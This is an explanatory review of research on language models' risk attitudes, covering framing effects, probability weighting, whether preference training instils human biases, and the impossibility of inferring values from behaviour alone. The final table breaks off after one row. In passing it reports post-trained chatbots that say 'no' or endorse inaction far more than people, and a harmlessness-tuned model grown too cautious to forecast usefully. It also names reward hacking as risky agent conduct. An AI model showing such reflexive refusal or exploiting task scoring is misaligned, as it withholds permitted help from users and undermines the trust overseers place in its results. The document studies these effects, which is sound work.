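Models can show large framing effects even if they have little loss aversion. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices like the one about saving 200 of 600 people and required an immediate answer. All six chose the safe option less often when the question described losses. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording.

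Reading more about the options often reduced the effect. Models could choose to see up to four of seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. Between no cards and four, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble and so favoured the safe option under either wording, which means that GPT-4.1's smaller gap doesn't necessarily show that it became less sensitive to the wording.

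Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found framing effects in the opposite direction. He gave seven models 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter, and the models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. A positive score means the detail moved the answer in the direction it typically moves people, and a score of 1 would mean the answer moved across the whole scale.

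| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |

Anchoring affected all seven models in the same direction as it affects people, while framing reliably had the opposite effect to the one it has on people. Loss aversion also leaned in the opposite direction to people's in every model, but the size of the effect varied across the five scenarios, so the average is very uncertain. Kraishan suggests that a model that maximised expected value would produce this result on these questions. The other three biases were small or unreliable. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce any of the six biases.

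The two studies used different models and different questions. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) shows how much the questions can matter. Payne gave five models scenarios with three options that had equal average payoffs but different amounts of risk. In a story about a sports final, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was losing and 1% of the time when the score was level. Most of the military scenarios also showed more risk-taking under threat of loss, as prospect theory predicts. But in a story about changing careers, the models chose the safest option 87% of the time when the choice was worded in terms of losses and 42% of the time when it was worded in terms of gains. When Payne gave two of the models the same choices as purely mathematical problems, the framing effect disappeared.

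The sports result is the most dramatic evidence of bias but not the cleanest, because a sensible coach might also choose differently in the two versions. One version described a tied game and the other a team 15 points behind with two minutes left, and a team that far behind has little to lose by gambling.

Whether a model works through a problem before answering also seems to matter. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on gambles with simple payoffs. Reasoning models, which do work through the problem first, ignored the difference between gain and loss wordings and mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Conversational models were more sensitive to the wording than the 360 people who made the same choices. Neither type closely resembled people overall. The highest correlation between a leading model's choices and people's was 0.42,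 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model can calculate the answer to Ge and colleagues' gambles, whereas Kraishan's scenarios require a judgement on a scale. This may explain why reasoning removed the framing effect in one study but not the other.

A model can also be sensitive to wording without changing its answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a specialised model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. On a classic framing problem, Jev chose the safe option 100% of the time under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording. In the original human study, the share of people choosing the safe option fell from 72% to 22%. But the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by an average of 34 points. In a reworded problem, it lowered that probability by 11 points, so here too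 the direction of the effect depended on the scenario.

### Small probabilities

Even-odds gambles can't show whether a model overweights rare events. Probability weighting makes people more cautious about a 50% chance of a gain but more willing to gamble on a 5% chance. A model could be neutral at 50% and still recommend phone insurance because it overweights a 5% risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and note that unlikely but extreme outcomes are especially important for safety.

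Ge and colleagues estimated probability weighting directly. They gave the odds of each gamble as percentages or as a list of 20 or 100 past results. In the table, 1 means no distortion and a lower number means small probabilities get too much weight.

| | Stated odds | Past results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
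| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With stated odds, most models appear to weight probabilities much as people do. But the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so quite different parameters could predict the same choices. When Ge and colleagues fitted another version of prospect theory to the same human answers, the figure for people dropped from 0.79 to 0.13. GPT-5.1's figure of 0.81 is also doubtful, because the model's choices closely followed average payoffs. The researchers advise against treating the numbers as precise estimates.

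The other fitted values don't settle the question. For Qwen2.5-32B, Corazzini and colleagues found no distortion for gains (1.00) but some for losses (0.80). A value of 0.80 means weighting a 5% chance of a loss as if it were about 9%, compared with 11% for Tversky and Kahneman's students. Wang and colleagues' estimates for seven models ranged from 0.58, which means strongly overweighting small probabilities, to 3.65, which means almost ignoring them.

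The St. Petersburg game provides indirect evidence about much smaller probabilities. In this puzzle, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each further toss. Every possible toss adds $1 to the average prize (the tenth, for example, adds a 1-in-1,024 chance of $1,024), so the average is infinite, but people offer only a small sum to play.

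*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for their highest bid to play a coin-toss game. With some randomness in the answers, 26 gave a finite bid, and the median was $10, which looks like a human bid. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models bid its expected value of $21. A model that ignored chances below 1% would have counted only the first six tosses and bid $6, and one that overweighted them would have bid more than $21.

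These bids show that models can weight tiny probabilities correctly in a calculation, but not that they do so when they make choices. The unlimited game is always at least as good as the limited one, so a model that bids $10 for the unlimited game and $21 for the limited one isn't consistently maximising anything. It may be repeating a typical human answer to the well-known unlimited game and calculating an answer to the unfamiliar limited one.

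Imperatrice and colleagues tested for a related human tendency to prefer removing one risk completely even when another option would prevent more harm. Probability weighting could produce this preference, because the curve is steepest near zero. Jev did not make this mistake in any of its 500 answers to the original problem, but made it in 17% of answers to a reworded version. For that version, the error rate was 0.4% with the options in one order and 34% in the other, so the order mattered far more than any settled attitude to small risks.

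### From stated gambles to an agent's behaviour

An agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) rarely gets exact odds and a single quantity to maximise. An agent updating a company's database, for example, first has to notice that the update could destroy records, then judge how likely that is. A model that calculates the value of a stated gamble perfectly could still overlook this risk.

Even replacing numbers with words can change a model's choices. Wang and colleagues replaced the probabilities in their gambles with phrases such as "highly unlikely", matching each phrase to the probability each model seemed to assign to it. The models became less consistent and their fitted parameters changed. Mikaelson and colleagues found that results in some scenarios were unstable when the question didn't specify a goal, and that telling the model to maximise a particular quantity could change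 its choice. Choices hardly changed when a bad result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes tests closer to an agent's work. Models navigate from partial observations, judge how urgently patients need care, and invest using unreliable market signals. They receive information step by step, report how risky the situation seems, and then choose what to do. Unlike a gamble with stated odds, these tests can distinguish a model that underestimates a danger from one that recognises and accepts it. But the model still chooses from a set of categories in a test.

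A model's ratings of outcomes can also differ from its choices. Marks and Vollberg asked nine models to rate how good or bad each gain or loss would feel, one at a time. Eight of them rated gains as more intense than equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles. The ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices better than the sums of money did.

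Models' choices in a questionnaire may similarly differ from their actions in a real task. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with what they do as agents. They have not yet tested whether a model's certainty equivalents predict risky conduct such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A direct test would give an agent a task with a rare but severe failure, let it discover the odds, and measure how much it gives up to avoid that failure.

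## Does preference training cause the biases that models show?

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, strengthens some human-like biases and weakens others. Researchers don't yet know how much of this comes from human preference labels, because most studies compare a base model with a finished chatbot that has been through many kinds of training. In the experiment that comes closest to an answer, language models learned loss aversion from loss-averse preference labels, but those labels came from an equation, not from people.

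### The certainty effect in GPT-3 and its successors

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, reported that post-trained models showed several human biases more strongly than their base models. One was the certainty effect, a tendency to favour an outcome because it is certain. The researchers tested it with pairs of questions like this one:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
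| Both options risky | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| One option certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

The bottom row multiplies both probabilities by four, so someone who weights outcomes by their true probabilities will choose the same letter in both rows. But many people choose A when both options are risky and switch to B when B is certain. Probability weighting predicts this switch. The 1992 formula gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.61 and certainty a weight of 1, but it gives chances of 20% and 25% similar weights (0.26 and 0.29).

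The bias score is the share of B choices when B is certain minus the share when B is risky. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of these questions, 80% of people chose the certain option and 35% chose its risky counterpart, which would give a score of 0.45.

| Model family | Base model | After training on example answers | After RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | |
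| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | |

The rise from 0.24 to 0.67 between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 seems to be an effect of human raters, since OpenAI used RLHF only for the later model. But OpenAI didn't publish full training details, so something else may have changed too. Mistral's score also rose, though its developer had trained it only on example answers, without any preference labels. T5's rise was too small to be statistically significant.

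Base models are also hard to test because they often respond to a question with more questions. Itzhak and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that base models gave to each possible answer, but let post-trained models write their choice. A small check suggested that the scoring method made little difference. The form of the question mattered more for Mistral, whose base model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the researchers first showed it a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. Mistral's base model may therefore have had the bias all along, and post-training may only have taught it to answer in a way that revealed it. The other base models' scores stayed low.

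A single unrelated example also lowered text-davinci-003's score from 0.67 to 0.43, and GPT-4 scored 0.20 under the same conditions. So even in 2023, newer models weren't always more biased.

### Swapping the training examples

Two years later, three of the same researchers tested whether a model's biases come from its base model or from the examples used to tune it (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*). They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example answers. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset, a design they call cross-tuning, and did so three times with different random seeds, which produced 12 models. They then scored each model on 32 biases, on a scale from −1 (the opposite of the human bias) to 1.

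They then checked whether models with similar scores shared a base model or a tuning dataset. The silhouette score in the table measures how well a grouping fits. A score of 1 means tight, separate groups, and 0 means no real grouping.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
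| Tuning dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with different base models were 12% farther apart than models with the same one. For tuning datasets the difference was only 4%. The base model also mattered more when the researchers compared scores on individual scenarios (0.066 against 0.034), and again in six publicly available models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. This is good evidence that the base model shapes the overall pattern more than the choice of examples does. But a silhouette score of 0.104 still describes loose groups, and single biases don't all follow the overall pattern. These are the average scores for three of them:

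| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends on the base model, but loss aversion appears to depend on the tuning data. All six models trained on Tulu-2 had positive scores for loss aversion, and five of the six trained on Flan had negative ones. With 32 biases to check, one such pattern could easily be a coincidence. A separate version of OLMo, trained on Tulu-2 by OLMo's own developers, scored −0.02 for loss aversion.

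The 2023 and 2025 results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose one base model scores 0.1 on some bias and another scores −0.1, and that training on either dataset adds 0.4. The finished models score 0.5 and 0.3 whichever dataset was used, so they group perfectly by base model, even though post-training caused most of the bias in both. Cross-tuning compares tuned models with each other, so it shows where the differences between them come from, not how much bias the tuning added. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky suggest that a base model contains latent biases which later training brings out or adjusts.

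Tuning can shift a bias in either direction. The certainty effect rose from 0.09 to 0.17 when T5's developers tuned their model, but fell from 0.00 to −0.13 when OLMo's developers tuned theirs. Because Tulu-2 and Flan consist of example answers, cross-tuning doesn't show what preference labels would have added.

### A bias towards "no"

Post-training appears to cause two biases in moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. People often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act (omission bias). The models showed this bias more strongly than people did and usually endorsed inaction.

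In some of the dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others.

Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay. Cheung and colleagues found this bias in an experiment with 474 people, and again in one with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. 404 Media reports that in the Reddit dilemmas, changing the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7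 points.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. The chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, had neither. The result for Centaur shows that further training doesn't automatically produce these biases. They depend on what the model learns from, and Meta had trained the chatbot on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

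A model might inherit a "no" bias from people who hardly have one, because raters judge a chatbot's answers rather than answering the dilemmas themselves. Someone who would help the roommate under either wording may still prefer the chatbot that says "no", because it sounds more careful. Cheung and colleagues measured how people decide, which may differ from how they rate advice.

Optimisation could also magnify a very small preference. Suppose raters choose a "no" answer over an equally good "yes" answer 52.3% of the time, a gap of 4.6 points. If the base model gives each answer half the time, the formula for sycophancy gives an ideal policy with a gap of 15 points when the drift penalty k is 0.3, and 43 points when k is 0.1. The models' gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points are roughly this size. A tiny bias in the labels would therefore be enough to produce them, though this doesn't show that amplification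 happened.

The raters may instead have made no mistake, and the model may have generalised wrongly from correct labels. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a bomb. A model that learned "when in doubt, say no" from such cases might apply it to a question about a roommate. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could show raters "yes" and "no" answers to both wordings of each dilemma. If the raters show no preference for "no", they can't have taught the model that preference directly.

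### Predicting people and choosing like them

If post-training passes on human biases, we might expect it to make models more like people. Two large studies from 2026 tested this by measuring how well models predict human choices.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. They gave each model the rules of a game, a participant's role and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They then correlated these probabilities with people's actual decisions and counted a win for the version with the higher correlation.

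| Human choices to predict | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, such as bargaining over several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models were far better at predicting people who had a history with an opponent and might retaliate or return a favour. Post-trained models were better at predicting choices in one-shot games and, by 2.2 to 1, in lotteries. Even in the bargaining games, post-trained models predicted the first round better (61 to 32), but base models were far better from the second round on (82 to 4).

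The lottery result is the most relevant to risk, but it doesn't show that post-trained models share people's distortions. A model that only calculates average payoffs will predict people's choices well whenever most of them choose the option with the higher average. Correlation also ignores any constant difference, so a model that chose the safer lottery 20 percentage points more often than people did in every problem could still correlate perfectly with them.

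Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart think post-training moves models towards how people should choose, which helps the models predict people's choices when those choices are sensible. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For lotteries, a more informative test would use only the problems in which most people choose the option with the lower average payoff. A model that has inherited human risk attitudes should predict those choices, and one that calculates averages should get them wrong.

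*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* covers a much wider range of behaviour. In this paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments, and measured the probability language models gave to each response. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were below even the 0.2 standard deviations usually considered small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step.

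However, the gap has grown over successive generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16. Base models meanwhile became better at predicting people, so the growth comes from post-training. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may capture human heuristics and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites.

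These findings are compatible with Cheung and colleagues' results. A model that answers "no" far more often than people do is both more biased and less human-like, as is text-davinci-003, whose certainty effect of 0.67 was stronger than the 0.45 in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. An average over hundreds of experiments can also fall while a few biases grow. However, the widening gap in the Qwen models makes it less likely that post-training is, overall, copying human judgement into newer models.

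### How alignment training shifts attitudes to risk

Training that never mentions gambles can still make a model more cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained three versions of Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful or honest, each on about 60 example conversations. One example taught the model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. They trained a fourth version on all three sets together, about 180 examples, with a quarter held back for checking.

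When the researchers asked each model to describe its attitude to risk as an investor, the original model mostly called itself risk-neutral. The version trained on all three goals called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. It also invested less in a double-or-nothing gamble, and put less into a stock-market fund when the alternative was government bonds. Telling it to be risk-loving didn't easily undo this.

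The researchers also had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict their future investment. The average predicted investment score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after training on harmlessness and to 0.001 after training on all three goals. Training on a single goal improved the forecasts, but training on all three made the model too cautious to produce useful ones.

The model in this experiment seems to have generalised from avoiding harm to avoiding financial risk, although nobody taught it to overweight small probabilities. A chatbot might similarly generalise from refusing dangerous requests to saying "no" in moral dilemmas, so a chatbot's caution doesn't necessarily show that its raters were cautious. However, the experiment used a small model from 2023, and the newest models are close to risk-neutral in simple gambles even after far more safety training.

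In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. On a questionnaire that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8 before post-training and 25.6 after, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.9 to 22.7. Lower scores mean more caution, but all four fall in the questionnaire's "average" range. Consistency changed more clearly. The researchers fitted standard models of risky choice to each LLM's decisions between lotteries, and the best one predicted 70% of the base Llama's choices and 94% of the post-trained version's. A base model may therefore look unbiased partly because its choices are too erratic to show a bias.

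They then trained six models on preference labels with a known distortion, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit preference labels without a separate reward model. The labels came from an equation that simulated a loss-averse person's choices between pairs of lotteries, with Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 but no probability weighting, and with some random error. On new lotteries, the trained models' choices matched the equation's 85% to 93% of the time. Because of the random error, even a perfect copy of the equation would match only about 95% of the time.

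This is good evidence that a language model can learn a distorted attitude to risk from preference labels. The same method also taught models to be risk-seeking, so they weren't just becoming more cautious. But agreement of 85% to 93% makes the loss aversion they learned look stronger than it is, because two people with different values of λ still agree on easy choices.

The attitudes also didn't spread far. The researchers trained models with other equations and gave them a questionnaire about everyday risks. The risk-seeking version's answers shifted towards risk on money but changed much less on health, ethics and recreation. In ordinary RLHF, lotteries would be a tiny part of the data, and human raters would be less consistent than an equation.

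### What the comparisons leave out

To attribute a bias to human raters, we need two models that differ only in the human preference labels they were trained on. None of these studies includes such a pair.

| Study | What differs between the models | Role of human preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, GPT-3 | All of OpenAI's post-training, partly undisclosed | Mixed with other changes |
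| Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, Mistral and T5 | Training on example answers | None |
| Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky | Base model and example answers | None |
| Cheung and colleagues | All of Llama 3.1's post-training | Mixed with other changes |
| Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart | All post-training | Mixed with other changes |
| Binz and colleagues | All post-training, sorted by its main purpose | Mixed with other changes |
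| Ouyang, Yun and Zheng | Example conversations about ethics | None |
| Wang, Li and Chen, DPO experiment | Preference labels | Replaced by an equation |

The studies with no preference labels show that biases can grow, shrink or change direction without any rater comparing two answers. So when a finished chatbot is more biased than its base model, raters' preferences are only one of several possible causes.

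Example answers can also reflect human judgement, since people write many of them. A contractor who writes "I'd buy the insurance, just to be safe" may teach a model the same distortion as a rater who prefers that answer. The model would still inherit the distortion from people, but better preference labels wouldn't prevent it.

### AI graders and checkable tasks

The role of human raters has also changed since InstructGPT. Companies can now train models using ratings from people, grades from another language model, or results from a program that checks whether a maths answer is right or code works. Leading companies don't publish how much they use each one, so outsiders can't tell what share of a 2026 chatbot's training depends on human preference labels. Lambert describes AI-generated data increasingly replacing human annotation, which suggests that the share is falling.

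Training a model on tasks with checkable answers limits the influence of a rater's attitude to risk. People choose the problems and may write the correct answers, but a program that checks an expected-value calculation gives no credit for overweighting a 5% chance. This may be why reasoning models tend to choose by average payoff. This training doesn't help with questions that have no checkable answer, such as how strongly to warn a user about a rare side effect.

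AI graders are a second route by which human biases could reach a model. A grader is trained on human writing, and often on human preference labels too, so it may have picked up people's biases. It passes a bias on to a new model only if it has the bias, the bias affects which answers it chooses, and the new model learns the bias from those choices.

Separate experiments provide evidence for each step from human raters to a grader to a new model, but no study described here follows one human bias through all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels favour typical text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that changing an AI judge's instructions altered how sycophantic their model became.

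A grader could strengthen a bias that it learned from people. The raters who overweight the 5% risk of a broken phone prefer the needless insurance 62% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores it 0.5 higher. If a grader learns from these raters and then labels new pairs by picking the answer it predicts people would prefer, it will pick the insurance nearly every time, even though only a small majority of the raters' choices favoured it. If it picks the insurance in 95% of cases, a reward model fitted to its labels will score the insurance 2.9 higher.

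An AI grader might instead remove the distortion in attitudes to risk. If the answers state the odds and the grader works out the average cost, it will correctly reject the $30 insurance. The newest models could therefore judge such questions better than people do, though they would be less reliable where they are sensitive to wording or where an answer doesn't mention the risk. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model should test how it judges risk rather than assume it is as biased as people or free of bias.

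### An experiment that changes only the labels

The simplest way to settle the question would be to train copies of one base model on the same prompts and answers, and change only who chooses the better answer. Some prompts would ask for advice about small, clearly stated risks, such as the $400 phone, where the average cost is a sensible standard. All copies would first learn from the same example answers, so that they respond to questions properly. The researcher would then give each copy one of these treatments:

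| Treatment | Source of the preference labels |
|---|---|
| No preference training | None |
| Ordinary raters | People compare the answers as in normal RLHF |
| Corrected labels | The answer with the better average outcome wins, with random errors added |
| AI grader | A language model compares the answers |

The corrected labels need the random errors because people's labels are noisy. Without the errors, the corrected labels would be both less biased and more consistent than people's labels, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

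To test for probability weighting, the researcher would find the highest price at which each model recommends insurance, for several chances of the phone breaking. At a 5% chance, the average cost is $20 and the 1992 formulas predict a limit of about $33. Suppose the model without preference training recommends insurance up to $25, the one trained on corrected labels up to $21, and the one trained on ordinary raters' labels up to $31. The raters' distortion would then have added $10 to the limit, because the labels for those last two models differ only in that distortion. The model without preference training would have some of the bias before seeing any preference labels, because its $25 limit is above the $20 average cost.

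If corrected labels and raters' labels both raised the limit to $31, the raters' misjudgement of risk couldn't be the cause. Preference training might instead be making models more cautious in general. Testing models at different probabilities would help to check this, because overweighting small risks should make a model pay too much at 1% and 5% but too little at 50%, while general caution should make it pay too much at all three.

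Choices that mix gains with losses would test for loss aversion. Testing the labels, the reward model and the policy separately would show where a distortion disappears or grows. Prompts about unfamiliar subjects, such as medical side effects, would show whether the model had learned a general attitude to risk or only a pattern specific to choices about phones.

Each treatment would need many training runs. In the cross-tuning experiment, three runs of T5 on the same Tulu-2 data gave loss-aversion scores of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.19. If scores typically vary by about 0.1 from run to run, comparing two treatments with three runs each gives a margin of error of about 0.2, as large as most of the effects in that experiment. Twenty runs each would reduce it to about 0.06. That many runs is practical for small models but not for the largest ones, so the researcher would also have to repeat the experiment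 with at least one other base model and check whether the effect changes with size.

A positive result would show that raters can pass on a distortion when many prompts involve risk. To find out whether they do so in practice, the researcher could cut these prompts to 1% of the data and fill the rest with ordinary comparisons of tone, accuracy and style. A final stage of training on maths and code would then test whether the distortion survives the kind of training current models receive.

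## Can a learner separate values from misjudgements?

A learner that observes only people's behaviour can't separate their values from their misjudgements, even if it predicts that behaviour perfectly. It also needs assumptions about how people choose. With fairly mild assumptions and well-chosen questions, it can separate how people weight probabilities from how they value outcomes. But no model of human choice is exactly right, and researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong one does.

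### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose someone always buys the $30 insurance for their $400 phone, which has a 5% chance of breaking. An AI assistant that will soon make such purchases for them has to work out why. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into choices. The planner contains all the person's biases. An explanation fits if its planner, applied to its reward, produces the observed behaviour. At least four explanations fit here:

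| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be insured (buying scores 1, not buying 0) | Picks the option with the highest reward | Buy |
| Not to be insured (buying scores −1, not buying 0) | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Not buy |
| Nothing in particular (both score 0) | Buys, whatever the reward | Either |
| To save money (buying scores −30, not buying −20) | Overweights the 5% risk but is otherwise rational | Not buy |

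Observing a person's choices at every price and every level of risk still wouldn't separate their values from their misjudgements. We could explain all of those choices by giving 1 point to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and assuming that they are perfectly rational. We could also explain the same choices by reversing the points and assuming that the person always minimises their reward.

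Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. A planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

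The theorem assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation and how the environment works, so more data can't help. It is so strong because it allows the planner to be any rule for turning rewards into behaviour, however absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can't establish what ought to be the case without some further assumption.

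### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this principle would identify the right explanation of a person's behaviour. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the person does is a million characters long. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the same behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward, so it can't be much shorter than a million characters. The first three explanations in the table are hardly any longer than that, because each needs only the behaviour program and a few extra lines. They are therefore always among the simplest explanations, provided the programming language can express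 the additions in a few lines.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite version that is about equally simple. If we reverse the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a line or two. So a learner can't reliably use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If we also count running time, the planner that ignores the reward does well, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour program. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, we exclude the first three explanations but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the person acts from pure habit on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

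Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation has to account for the size of every bias, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weak, because the degenerate explanations have to reproduce the same complex behaviour. If the brain contains something like goals and a biased way of pursuing them, describing those could be the shortest way to reproduce the behaviour. The sensible explanation and its mirror image would then both be among the simplest.

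### Reasonable assumptions and other kinds of evidence

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Some are hard to dispute, such as the assumption that people usually pick the better option when the choice is easy. This rules out the interpretation that a person always picks what they want least.

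Engineers using the Bradley–Terry model make this assumption when they require β to be positive. This rules out a negative β with reversed rewards, which would predict exactly the same labels. Similarly, Knox and colleagues assume that people judge by regret when they prove that regret-based labels can identify a reward.

A positive β doesn't show whether the person who buys the insurance values it or overweights the risk. The assistant could tell them that insurance costs $10 a year more on average than going without, and ask whether they still want it. They might cancel it, or they might reply that peace of mind is worth $10. If they cancel, calling the original purchase a distortion assumes that reflection brings people closer to their values. Most people would accept this, but it is a normative assumption too.

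What people say is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. A learner that took a dishonest politician's speeches literally would learn the wrong values. In the optimistic case described in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would teach a learner what people mean by these words, and it could then learn much more from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too alike to separate from a few examples. Armstrong argues that anchoring on an irrelevant number is formally very close to a taste, and quite different from other biases such as hindsight bias. A learner might then sort the labelled examples correctly but misclassify new ones, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories have no clear boundary.

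In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, because their values should be the same in both cases but their biases may differ. For instance, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. The comparison could expose some biases, but not one that affects actions and approval equally. Someone who overweights a 5% risk when insuring their own phone may well do the same when rating a chatbot's advice about insurance.

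Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help separate their values from their misjudgements. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to stay in the hand. She may want to win money, estimate her chances of winning from the cards, and stay in because they are above 50%. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, estimate her chances from his confident manner, and stay in because they are below 50%. Seeing which procedure she follows would show which explanation is right. For a real person, though, we would first have to know which parts of the brain represent the cards, Bob and the chance of winning.

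### Separating probability weighting from value

The problem becomes much easier if the learner considers only a limited family of biases. Suppose a rater would pay up to $100 to remove a 5% risk of losing their family photos, and the learner doesn't know how much they value the photos. The photos may be worth $2,000 to a rater who uses the true probability, or about $900 to one who treats 5% as 11%, as the 1992 formula for losses predicts. The learner can distinguish these explanations by asking about other risks, but not by repeating the question about a 5% risk. The table shows the most each rater would pay, ignoring the curvature of the value function.

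| Risk of losing the photos | Worth $2,000, true probabilities | Worth $900, 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $36 |
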